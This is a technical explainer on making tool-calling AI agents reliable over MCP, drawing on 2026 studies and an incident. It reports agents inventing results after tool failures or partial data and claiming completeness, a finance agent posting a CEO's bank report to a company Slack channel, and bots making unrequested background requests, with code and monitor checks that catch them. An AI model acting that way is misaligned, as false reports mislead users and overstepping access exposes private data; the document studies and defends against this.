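Some calls fail because the model leaves out a bracket or writes "yes" where the schema requires `true`. Constrained decoding prevents such errors while the model is writing. The host or the model's vendor converts the tool's schema into a set of rules about which text may come next. Before each token, software compares these rules with what the model has written so far and sets the probability of every token that would break them to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token t is

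p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), with the sum running over every u in A.

Suppose the model has just written `"notifyAttendees":` and the schema requires `true` or `false`. The model gives "no" a probability of 60%, `false` 30% and `true` 10%. The software removes "no", which leaves `false` with 0.30 / 0.40 = 75% and `true` with 25%. The call is now certain to fit the schema, but the chance that the tool emails everyone has risen from 10% to 25% because the software removed "no" without taking its meaning into account.

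OpenAI and Anthropic offer constrained decoding through the `strict` setting. Constrained decoding would probably have helped the largest model that Paschalides and colleagues tested, which failed many runs because its calls were malformed. But vendors support only part of the schema language, and a reply that reaches its length limit can still end mid-call, so the host should check the finished call against the full schema.

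Constrained decoding can also hide that the model lacks information. If `eventId` is required and must begin with `ev_`, a model that has started the call without the identifier has to make up a realistic-looking one, such as `ev_1234`, because the format doesn't allow "unknown". The developer can give the model an alternative, such as an `ask_user` tool or permission to leave an input empty when the service doesn't need it.

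### Six checks on one call

Suppose the user, who works in Berlin, knows two people called Dana. Dana Weiss works for the client, and Dana Okafor is a colleague. A calendar search for "Dana" returns Tuesday's contract review with Weiss, `ev_48c1`, and Wednesday's budget review with Okafor, `ev_5b07`. The model then writes this call:

```json
{
  "name": "calendar_move_event",
  "arguments": {
    "eventId": "ev_5b07",
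    "newStart": "2026-12-10T14:00:00",
    "timeZone": "Europe/Berlin",
    "notifyAttendees": false
  }
}
```

The call fits the schema but would move the wrong meeting. The host can check it in the following order, starting with the checks that take little work and give a definite answer.

| Check | Who or what can make it | An error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool exists | Code | The model calls `calendar_reschedule`, which no server offers |
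| 2. The inputs fit the schema | Code | The model leaves out the time zone |
| 3. The identifiers exist | Code, with the service's data | The model makes up an event ID |
| 4. The person and time zone are the intended ones | Code can find the doubt, and a model or the user resolves it | The model picks the other Dana |
| 5. The action matches the request | A second model or the user, and code in simple cases | The model cancels the meeting instead of moving it |
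| 6. Business rules hold | Code | The new time clashes with another meeting |

Code can check the tool's name, and check the arguments against the schema, without contacting the calendar. If no tool has the name the model wrote, the host should reject the call rather than run the tool with the most similar name, because the nearest match to `calendar_reschedule` could be a tool that removes events. Invalid values can still pass the schema. The pattern for `newStart` accepts `2026-13-45T99:99:00`, and `timeZone` accepts any text, so code should also check that the date and time are real and look up the zone in the standard list of time zone names.

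The host can check an identifier by looking up the event in the calendar. It can also keep a list of every identifier that tools have returned during the task and reject all others. This is stricter, since an invented identifier might belong to a real event. The call above passes both checks because the search returned both meetings.

Only the fourth check catches the wrong Dana. Code can count the contacts who match the name and stop the call if there are two. It can often narrow them down too. Here, the user asked for an update to the client record, and only Weiss has one. The agent has to look up that record before it moves the meeting, so it helps to finish all the searches before the first write, and the task still needs only five calls. A model can weigh looser clues, such as an email from Weiss that morning about a delay. If it's still unclear which Dana the user meant, the agent should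 ask them to choose between the contract review with Dana Weiss on Tuesday and the budget review with Dana Okafor on Wednesday. If it only asked "Shall I move the meeting with Dana?", the user could say yes without making clear which one they meant.

Suppose the model picks the right meeting but writes `America/New_York`, because the client's office is there. The schema accepts this too. In December Berlin is six hours ahead of New York, so the meeting would start at 20:00 for the user, and a rule about working hours would stop it. With `Europe/London` the meeting would start at 15:00 in Berlin, which is still Thursday afternoon and within working hours, so no business rule would catch the mistake. Code can catch it by comparing the call's time zone with the one in the user's calendar settings. A difference isn't always a mistake, since the user may be travelling or may have meant 14:00 in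 Dana's time zone. The assistant should show the time in both zones and ask which the user meant.

The calendar server receives the call but not the user's words, so it can't check whether the action matches the request. The host has both. For a simple request like this one, code can enforce a crude limit, such as one moved event, emails only to that event's attendees and one changed client record. Less predictable requests need a second model to compare the request with the proposed call and judge whether the call does what the user asked and nothing more. Before that check, the host should replace the identifiers with what they stand for. The model can't detect the mistake from "move `ev_5b07`", but it may detect that "move the budget review with Dana Okafor" has nothing to do with a client.

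A second model also makes mistakes. In ToolFailBench, two models acted as judges and labelled the same runs using the same definitions. Soni reports their agreement as 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were labelling finished runs, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well a model would judge a call in advance. It still suggests that nobody should rely on a second model for something that code can establish.

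Business rules cover things like working hours, double bookings, minimum notice for clients and records that nobody may edit. Code applies these rules every time, whereas the model may overlook them if they are in the system prompt. Rules that should hold for every application belong on the server. The server should also check again for clashes when it makes the change, because somebody may have booked Thursday at 14:00 since the host checked.

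When a check fails, the host returns the reason to the model instead of a result, so the model can correct the call or ask the user. Some actions need a person's approval even after every check passes.

### The finance agent that posted to the wrong channel

In October 2026 Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, described in Business Insider how an AI agent had revealed his bank balances to his colleagues (summarised in Heaton, 2026, *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*). Mac had set up a "CFO" agent to write a monthly report on his personal accounts, which it could read but not move money from. The report was meant only for Mac, in "My Personal Exec Team", a group chat he had set up for his agents. On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report to "Exec-team", a channel in the company's Slack. Mac found out when his head of product wrote to him,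 assuming he had meant to post the company's balance.

The agent, a Grok Bot from Elon Musk's AI company, posted under Mac's name. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, the report detailed the cost of a home gym, down to the drains for its septic tank. When Mac complained, the bot apologised and offered to delete the message if it was still up.

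Mac hadn't meant to give the finance agent access to Slack. He had connected his work account to another agent, and all his agents shared the same connections. Ancell (2026) adds in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that the agents ran on one cloud computer. The read-only access to his bank worked as intended, since no money moved, but the harmful write took place in Slack.

The first three checks would probably have passed this call, because the posting tool and the channel both existed and a message is only text. Constrained decoding wouldn't have helped either. The fourth check would have caught the error if applied to the destination. When Mac chose the group chat, the host could have stored its identifier, and code could have compared every later destination with it. Comparing names would have been less safe, because a search that tolerates small differences might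 match "Exec-team" with "My Personal Exec Team". Code could also have read the channel's member list and held back the report if anyone but Mac was on it. Unlike comparing identifiers, this check would work even if Mac had picked the wrong channel himself.

The report ran on a schedule, so Mac may not have been there to answer a question. In that case, the host should hold the message until the user returns. Some calls don't follow from any instruction, even a standing one. Heaton reports a test by NewCore, a company that sells access controls for agents, in which two Grok Bots on employees' accounts made 31 requests to services such as email and Slack over five days while nobody was talking to them. One owner had turned down the bot's offer of a morning check-in four times. All 31 requests were reads, and none reached any data because NewCore's software held each one for the owner's approval.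 The bots' maker told NewCore that these background check-ins were a built-in feature, and on 12 November it added a setting to turn them off. When there is no request to compare a call against, the host needs a rule that the user set in advance, for example that the agent may read the calendar unprompted but may not post anything.

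## How connections fail and what an error tells the agent

A call that passes every check can still fail after it leaves the host. The calendar may reject the change, the network may lose the reply, or the database may return an outdated record. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) sort such failures by what the agent receives and how long the problem lasts, and the right response depends on both.

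### What arrives instead of a good result

| What arrives | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | The calendar rejects the move because someone has already cancelled the meeting | Read the reason, then correct the call, ask the user or stop |
| Wrong value | The client database returns Dana's old email address | Check the record's date, or compare the address with the one on the meeting invitation |
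| Malformed value | The calendar returns the attendees as one long piece of text, although the output schema requires a list | Have code reject the result, then read the event again |
| Late reply | A database search takes 50 seconds, but the host stops waiting after 30 | Narrow the search or allow more time |
| No reply | The mail server receives the email to the attendees but never confirms it | Stop waiting after a set time, then look in the sent folder before doing anything else |

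Explicit errors are the easiest to handle because the agent learns that something went wrong. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compared them with quieter failures by causing tools to fail on purpose, a method called fault injection. The researchers ran five agents, each a combination of a model and the software around it, through 120 scenarios. In 40 scenarios the tool timed out, returned an error or changed its format, and the agents passed 92% of these tests, for instance by reporting the error without inventing a result. In another 40, the tool returned outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without any error, and the agents passed only 48%. When asked for India's current population, three of the five agents gave the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion as current, although the tool's result included the year. The researchers wrote the bad-data scenarios and didn't test the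 strongest models, so the gap may differ for other agents.

### How long the problem lasts

A permanent failure recurs until somebody fixes the cause. If the user's sign-in doesn't allow changes to client records, retrying won't help, so the agent should stop and report what access it needs.

A temporary failure clears up on its own. For example, the database may lock Dana's record for a second while a colleague saves a change, and the agent can wait and try again.

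Some failures are intermittent. For example, an overloaded mail server may accept one email and reject the next two. The host should space out its retries and limit their number. It should also alert whoever runs the connector, because occasional successes can otherwise hide the problem for weeks.

A single failure often doesn't reveal which of these it is, and agents tend to treat it as temporary. In the written reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the models usually attributed the failure to the format of their inputs and tried again with small changes, or switched to a similar tool. In one run about car prices, every tool denied access. The model wrote, "Might be permission issue; perhaps we cannot get data. Could stop", but it kept trying until it ran out of turns.

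Retrying helps only if the problem goes away. When Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to their weakest agent, it passed all ten timeout scenarios instead of three, but with outdated data it passed three instead of four. Retries also raised its score on refused permissions from three to ten, presumably because the simulated refusal disappeared on the second attempt, whereas a real one would usually remain. Retrying a write can also carry out the action twice.

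### What developers report

Iannillo and colleagues collected issue reports and discussions of code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers in September 2025 to find out which failures developers encounter. They filtered these down to 57,240 threads and had the language model gpt-4o sort them. Of these threads, 14,829 described a failure, and 70% of those described an explicit error. Wrong values accounted for 14%, missing replies for 8%, malformed values for 4% and late replies for 2%. The remaining 2% were unclear. Among failures whose kind and duration were both clear, 91% were permanent and fewer than 1% were transient.

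These are shares of issue reports, so they don't show how often calls fail in operation. The reports don't record how many calls succeeded, and a fault that stopped every call for a month may count the same as one that a single user saw once. People also tend to report problems they can reproduce. If a calendar search times out but works a second later, hardly anyone will open an issue, and if a database returns a plausible but wrong address, perhaps nobody will notice. Temporary failures and wrong values therefore probably make up a larger share of all failures than the reports suggest. The collection also doesn't include companies' private servers.

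In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) studied the causes of failures by reading 407 issues about servers written in Python. They sorted the faults mainly by where in the system they need to be fixed. Some issues described more than one fault, so there were 419 labels in total.

| Class of fault | Labels | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server and tool configuration | 133 | 32% | A tool sends the database a badly formed query |
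| Server and host configuration | 120 | 29% | The host looks for the server program in the wrong folder |
| Server setting | 115 | 27% | A software package that the server needs is missing |
| Documentation | 29 | 7% | The README gives a wrong setup step |
| General programming | 22 | 5% | A typing error in the code crashes the server |

An agent can't fix most of these faults by retrying or changing its inputs, because somebody has to install a package, correct a path or rewrite a tool. Many of the faults appear as soon as the server starts or the tool is called, so developers can catch them before release by running every tool once from the same host that users will have. They should also check the outside service afterwards, because five of the labels went to tools that logged an operation as successful when it hadn't had the intended effect.

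The researchers also surveyed 41 people who work with MCP. Two-thirds of those who answered the question had encountered problems with tool responses, such as results too long for the model's context window, but only 18 of the 419 labels concerned such problems. Across all 29 kinds of fault in the survey, the ones with more reports still tended to be the ones more people had encountered. Issue reports can therefore help in choosing what to test, but are a poor guide to how common any one fault is.

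Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, started from the same collection of repositories as Iannillo and colleagues and read 833 threads about faults in running servers. Problems with tools accounted for 23%, mismatched data and schemas for 18%, and stored state and settings for 17%. Their cases include real examples of the quieter failures:

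- A note-taking server returned nothing for an address that contained an underscore, although matching notes existed.
- A server for Jupyter, a program for writing and running code in notebooks, returned the code in a cell as a list with one character per line.
- A tool for running code never finished, so the agent never received a reply.
- A browser tool stopped after 15 seconds while it was still entering text, because its time limit was too short for the job.

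### An experiment with broken tools

Iannillo and colleagues used their collection to build MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its servers and alters, delays or withholds results. It chooses each type of failure in proportion to how often that type appears in the issue reports. They tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. They ran each model in three frameworks (ready-made software for running agents): the planning loop from the MCP-Bench benchmark, OpenAI's Agents SDK, and LangChain.

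Each of the six combinations attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: without MCP-Injector, with MCP-Injector passing everything through unchanged, and with MCP-Injector introducing faults. A language model scored the resulting 1,350 runs.

Faults reduced the average task-completion score by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. However, 93% of runs still finished, compared with 98% when MCP-Injector changed nothing. In most cases, the agent still gave the user an answer, but a much worse one.

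Part of this loss was unavoidable. Each task used only one server, and the injected failure usually affected all of that server's tools from the first call to the last. Permanent failures made up 99.5% of the faults that occurred. An agent that gets an error from every call can't find the data, and the scoring gave little or no credit for admitting this. In one run the agent explained that it couldn't use the map search and offered to try something else, and it scored 0 on every measure. In another, the agent converted units from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.3. The drop in the score is therefore a better measure of the damage done by a broken server than of how sensibly the agents responded.

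The larger model was no more tolerant of faults than the smaller one. The researchers divided each model's score with faults by its score without them, so a ratio of 1 means no loss, and the two models' ratios differed by only 0.009. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.39 in the smaller model's favour to 0.37 in the larger one's, so the data are also consistent with a substantial advantage for either. The larger model finished 91.1% of its runs with faults and the smaller one 95.6%, but about half of this gap was also present without faults.

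This result can't be extended to the strongest models. Both models come from the same family, and they ran on a desktop computer with a context window of only 16,000 tokens. Without faults, they scored almost the same (8.37 and 8.13), so the experiment hardly compared a strong model with a weak one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found large differences between models. In runs with a fault, Llama-3.1-8B got the right result 19% of the time, Llama-3.1-70B 33% and DeepSeek-V4 68%. Each of those tasks had a way around the fault, which gave a more capable model a chance to do better.

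The evidence that the framework matters more than the size of the model is weak. Faults lowered scores least in LangChain. The drop was 0.93 points larger in the MCP-Bench loop (p = 0.048) and 0.84 points larger in OpenAI's SDK (p = 0.074). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the frameworks were equally tolerant of faults, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Only the MCP-Bench result is below that, and only just, with no correction for multiple comparisons. The MCP-Bench loop also made more calls, so its agents met an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 in LangChain and 1.8 in OpenAI's SDK. Iannillo and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. In a smaller comparison, Mazumder and Lia ran Gemini 2.5 Flash in two loops, and it passed 96 of 120 scenarios in both.

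The framework did affect what agents did next. The MCP-Bench loop makes a new plan in every round, and its agents switched to another tool after 68% of failed calls. The other two frameworks, OpenAI's SDK and LangChain, end the run as soon as the model writes an answer without a tool call. Their agents stopped using tools after 49% and 44% of failures, respectively. Switching makes sense if one tool is broken, but not if the sign-in for the whole service has expired.

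### MCP's two error routes

An MCP server can report a failure in two ways. The first is a protocol error, which takes the place of the result and has a numeric code. Servers use it when there is something wrong with the request itself, such as an unknown tool name or a missing part, and when the server itself breaks down:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "error": {
    "code": -32602,
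    "message": "Unknown tool: calendar_reschedule"
  }
}
```

The second is a tool execution error, which arrives as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. Servers use it when the request has the right form but the tool can't do the job. The service behind the tool may have failed, an input may be out of range, or a business rule may forbid the change:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
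  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "newStart is in the past. Today is 2026-12-07." }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients should pass tool execution errors to the model, which can often correct its inputs and try again. Clients may also pass on protocol errors, which the model is less likely to be able to fix.

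Servers sometimes report the wrong kind of error. Owotogbe and colleagues describe a case in which a client asked for a prompt template that didn't exist and the server's software reported an internal error instead of "not found". This makes a wrong name look like a server failure.

Some failures aren't reported by either route. A reply may never arrive, so the host has to set a time limit and, when it runs out, write its own error message for the model. A malformed value may also arrive in a result marked as a success. The client can catch it by checking the result against the output schema, as the specification recommends, but that check won't catch a wrong value of the right type.

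### An audit of 21 failures

A model can read an error message, but a host that handles failures in code needs typed fields, which have fixed names and meanings. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, tested how much a program can learn from these fields alone. Mehan drew 54 repositories at random from the official MCP registry and obtained errors from ten servers reachable online. Each test call named a tool that didn't exist, gave an input of the wrong type or asked for an impossible value. The calls produced 21 failures, including one rejected sign-in. Mehan judged each failure twice, first from the typed fields alone and then with the message text as well.

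| What the result reveals | From typed fields | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 | 21 |
| What kind of response is needed, such as correcting the request | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| Which tool, input or credential to fix | 0 | 18 |
| A repair that is ready to run | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when a retry is safe | 0 | 0 |

In three cases the text described an error but the typed fields indicated success. If a failed calendar update looked like this, a program that checked only `isError` would email the attendees that the meeting had moved when it hadn't. Eight failures had the code -32602, five involving unknown tools and three involving invalid inputs. A program can tell from this code that it should correct the request, but not which of these problems caused the failure.

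The audit is small, covering just ten servers, and Mehan alone coded the failures. It included only errors that an outsider could cause safely, with no rate limits, outages, timeouts or half-finished writes. A safe-retry rule matters most in those missing cases, and servers may give better information in them, at least in the text. The zeros for typed fields are a firmer result because the specification has no standard field for the specific cause of a tool execution error, how to fix it or when a retry is safe.

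Mehan also left out everything a host knows from other sources. A host with a copy of the tool list can tell an unknown tool from an invalid input without reading the error text, but it can't tell from the list whether the calendar will accept the same change in a minute.

Other protocols keep information for programs separate from explanations for people. HTTP, the protocol of the web, has a `Retry-After` field for how long to wait before trying again, and gRPC, a system for calls between programs, has a fixed set of status codes. Mehan proposes a similar split for MCP, with fields that the host can check and a separate explanation for the model. The host would still have to check those fields against its own information, because a server can report its own failure incorrectly.

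### A bad and a good error message

Suppose the assistant tries to move the contract review, but Lee organised the meeting and the calendar lets only the organiser move it. A bad error message would be:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "Error: update failed. Please try again." }
  ],
  "isError": true
}
```

The model can't tell from this what went wrong or whether the attendees have received a notification. The advice to try again is also wrong, because the failure is permanent. A good message answers these questions:

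```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Event ev_48c1 was not moved. It still starts at 2026-12-08T10:00:00Z, and no notifications were sent. Only the organiser, lee@firm.example, can move it. The same call will fail again. Ask the user whether to email Lee and request the change."
    }
  ],
  "isError": true,
  "_meta": {
    "firm.example/error": {
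      "code": "not_organiser",
      "target": "eventId",
      "changed": false,
      "retrySameCall": false
    }
  }
}
```

The model can now explain the problem and offer a next step. The connector's developer defined the fields under `firm.example/error`, so only a host written to read them can use them. Such a host can block an identical call even if the model ignores the text.

Sometimes the server can't determine whether the change went through, for instance because its connection to the calendar broke after it sent the update. The error message should then give the outcome as unknown, not as "The event was not moved", and include an instruction to look up the event with `calendar_list_events` before trying again.

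## Incomplete results and invented answers

A result with half its rows missing can look complete, whereas an error message shows the agent that it doesn't have the data. In one test by Kaynar and colleagues, an agent had to add up revenue, but a tool returned only half of the rows. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct total was $48,750.

The agent added up its rows correctly, so nothing in the answer looks wrong and the user has no reason to check it. If the tool had refused access, the agent would probably have said so, and the user could have found the figure elsewhere. An agent with write access may also act on incomplete data. If the calendar returns only two of a meeting's five attendees, the office assistant emails those two and reports that it has told everyone about the new time.

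### A test with real files and databases

Kaynar and colleagues count an answer as a fabrication if it states a specific wrong or unsupported result as fact, even if the agent worked it out correctly from incomplete data. To measure how often this happens, they built RetryRealistic, an isolated test environment with real files and file permissions, databases, a small local web server and a restricted command line. The agents had eight tools and were given 30 tasks, each with a known answer and a second way to reach it. The software caused a fault the first time an agent made a particular call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up on half of the retries, while the other six kinds of fault never cleared up.

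The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2,100 runs with a fault. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each final answer with the correct one. A run counted as an honest failure if the agent reported the data as unavailable or gave no result.

Llama-3.1-8B was correct least often, in 19% of runs, and fabricated answers in 26%. DeepSeek-V4 was correct most often, in 68% of runs, and fabricated answers in 6%. Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek, in 63% of runs, but fabricated answers more than three times as often, in 19%.

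| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Malformed output | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Network error | 58% | 14% | 28% |
| Sign-in required | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Command ends with an error | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| Not found | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| Database locked | 55% | 6% | 39% |

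The 38% figure for partial data is probably too low, because the agent received complete data in about a third of those runs. In those cases, it either never made the targeted call or got a result that was too short to cut.

The kind of fault explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication, 1.6 times as much as the choice of model, which explained about 4%. Most of the variation had other sources, such as differences between tasks.

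### Agents usually accept bad data at first contact

In the experiment, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times invented answers in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that retried at most once. This comparison is partly misleading, because partial data produces no visible failure, so all the runs with partial data fall into the second group.

When the data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of runs, and 28% of those runs ended in a fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, where the agent accepts the bad data when it first arrives and bases its answer on it. Some agents that didn't repeat the call may have noticed the problem and used another source.

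A second experiment gives stronger evidence because the tasks and the faulty call stayed the same and only the content of the reply varied. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs when the reply contained partial data, 20% when it was empty and 16% when it was a refusal. The share of honest failures hardly changed, but correct answers rose from 42% with partial data to about 60% with a refusal, presumably because more agents looked for the data elsewhere. Between those two conditions, DeepSeek's fabrication rate fell from 25% to zero, while that of Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, fell only from 37% to 33%.

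*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, reported a problem with a tool's result. They did so after 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values. They also reported problems in 27% of cases where the call had worked, so some of the reports in that 59% may not mean the model had detected the actual fault.

### Checking answers against tool outputs

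Kaynar and colleagues then added a Monitor, which uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to supervise the agent. Once an error has occurred, Sonnet reviews each step and can send the agent up to five corrections. Before the final answer goes out, the Monitor makes up to four checks:

1. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, code recomputes it from the rows that the tools returned.
2. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objects if none of them appears there. A correctly recomputed total passes even if no tool returned it.
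3. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to restate its result.
4. Sonnet checks whether the agent has answered the question that the user asked.

When a check fails, the Monitor returns the answer to the agent with an explanation, and the agent can revise it once. The user can therefore still get a correct answer if the Monitor's objection is mistaken.

With the Monitor, fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth check, fabrications were at 13.4% and correct answers at 54.7%. Some of the gain may come from Sonnet's corrections during the run, so the checks on the final answer may achieve less on their own. Supervision took an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. The final checks added at most one more call.

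The Monitor sometimes rejects correct answers. An early version simply asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. In the final version, the recomputation misinterpreted some tasks that required a derived value, such as a converted total, and rejected correct results. With the Monitor, Claude Haiku's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

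The Monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38% to 32%. Sonnet starts only after an error, and the Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Recomputing the total doesn't help either, because the code uses the same incomplete rows as the agent and would get $32,000 again. The second check also passes an answer even if only one of its main values appears in a tool output.

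### Written reasoning and instructions

When the researchers stopped the models from writing out their reasoning, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, and from 38% to 52% of those with partial data. The share of correct answers stayed the same. Writing out its reasoning can apparently help a model detect that something is missing.

Kraishan's results seem to show the opposite. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. But those ordinary models could still write out their reasoning, whereas Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning altogether. Kraishan also counted only the faults a model mentioned, so any it noticed but didn't mention counted as missed.

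Telling agents to report when data is unavailable and never make up a value reduced fabrications from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. The instruction worked best where the agent already had a sign that something was wrong. Fabrications after a denied permission fell from 15% to 6%, but with partial data they went from 38% to 40%. Similarly, Kraishan told two models to briefly check after every call whether the result was as expected, and they detected no more faults than before.

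In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues found that requiring a status line greatly reduced fabrication. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 requests for which the tool never returned a usable value. In 14.1% of its answers, the model stated an unsupported value or gave a false reason for not answering. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened in 45% of cases when the tool reported success and returned a blacked-out value. When the model had to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before each answer, the overall rate fell to 0.9%. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined includes instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

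Every tool call in this test failed, so the test can't measure how often a model would write `FAILED` after a good result. The truncated results also stopped before the requested value, so the model could detect that it was missing. If a tool returns only half a table and those rows are valid, the model has no such clue that the rest is missing.

### Stronger models

The four models in the Kaynar study were not among the strongest of late 2026, and the strongest may well fabricate less often. But several newer models have the same weakness. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, replaced the answers in web search results with plausible false ones. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated the false answer about half the time. They did so even for 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. Some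 of the 14 models in the wider study questioned a result in their reasoning, or even stated the right answer there, but still gave the user the false one.

The problem appears less often in office tasks. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) report that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of 690 simulated tasks. Many of the search tools return at most five results, and leading models still occasionally made errors because of this limit. In one failure, a model received five calendar events and assumed there were no others.

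### Row counts, page markers and completeness flags

A connector can make missing data visible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations match the name. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking which one the user meant. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

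| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One match, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One match, with the limit stated only in the tool description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match and a total count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When given a count of two, the newest models always opened the second record before deciding. A vague note was less useful because it also stopped them from acting in most runs with only one reservation. With a count, an agent can act when there is one match and ask when there are two.

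Many connectors don't indicate when more records exist than they return. The researchers had a model read the source code of 418 search tools. Among tools from MCP servers and agent toolkits that limit their results, 40% (85 tools) gave no such sign. In 73 of those, the underlying service supplied one but the connector dropped it. For example, Stripe's service reports whether there are more customers, but its `list_customers` tool leaves this out.

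In the office assistant's client database, suppose Dana Weiss has two records, one of them from a previous job. A search that returns one record at a time could send this result:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Showing 1 of 2 records for Dana Weiss. Use cursor p2 to read the other before changing either."
    }
  ],
  "structuredContent": {
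    "records": [
      { "id": "cl_207", "name": "Dana Weiss", "company": "Northgate" }
    ],
    "returned": 1,
    "totalMatches": 2,
    "hasMore": true,
    "nextCursor": "p2"
  },
  "isError": false
}
```

The first line means only that the server has finished the call, not that the data is complete. Zhao and colleagues note that the June 2025 version of MCP had no standard field for marking a tool result as partial, so here the connector's developer defines the count and the flag. The cursor is a marker that the agent sends back to get the next page of results.

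Agents may not use page markers, however. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as project trackers. After a reply that was too long to fit, no agent ever asked for the second part. This was a single deployment, and the newest models in the Zhao study behaved differently, but a developer shouldn't rely on the model to keep asking. The host's code can do more of the work:

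- Fetch the remaining pages automatically when there are only a few of them.
- Hold back any write that depends on a search while `hasMore` is true.
- Get totals from a tool that calculates them over all records in the database, so that the model doesn't add up a single page.
- Treat an expired page marker as an error. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, warns against returning the first page again instead, because the client could then take an incomplete set for a complete one.

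### When the service hides the gap

Sometimes a service returns incomplete or wrong results with no warning for the connector to pass on. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked 14 public research services for more records per page than they allow. Six returned fewer records than requested, without an error. Some services also ignored a misspelled filter and counted every record.

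The host can detect when a service ignores a filter by running two extra queries. For example, the number of overdue invoices in Berlin plus the number outside Berlin must equal the number of all overdue invoices. If there are 120 in total and the service ignores the city, it returns 120 both for Berlin and for outside Berlin, which adds up to 240.

In a test with such faults, three GPT-5.6 models gave a wrong count in 59% to 89% of runs. When the host made this check and withheld any count that failed it, the models gave a wrong count in at most 1.4% of runs. A warning to the model was less reliable. Seven openly available models gave wrong counts in 70% of runs after a warning, and in 18% when the prompt also allowed them to answer that the count "cannot be determined".

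Withholding results means users get fewer answers. If a quarter of calls were faulty, Dip and colleagues estimate that the seven models would answer 67% of questions with the check, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without it, they would answer 90%, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. The check also misses faults that affect all three counts consistently.

The agent should also have to say what it couldn't read. Instead of "Total revenue: $32,000", it would say "The 40 of 80 rows I could read add up to $32,000, so this is not the full total." The host can also add the row counts to the answer, so the user sees them even if the model leaves them out.

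## Retrying without doing the action twice

The office assistant asks the mail server to email Dana and Lee about the new time, and after 30 seconds the host stops waiting for a reply. The email may have failed, it may still be in a queue, or it may have gone out and only the confirmation got lost. The timeout looks the same in all three cases. If the assistant sends the email again, Dana and Lee may get it twice, and if it doesn't, they may never get it. Searching the sent folder doesn't always show which one happened. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) points out that an empty search result is also consistent with all three, because the folder may not have updated yet.

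### Four cases where the reply misleads

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes four ways a tool's reply can differ from what happened in the outside system.

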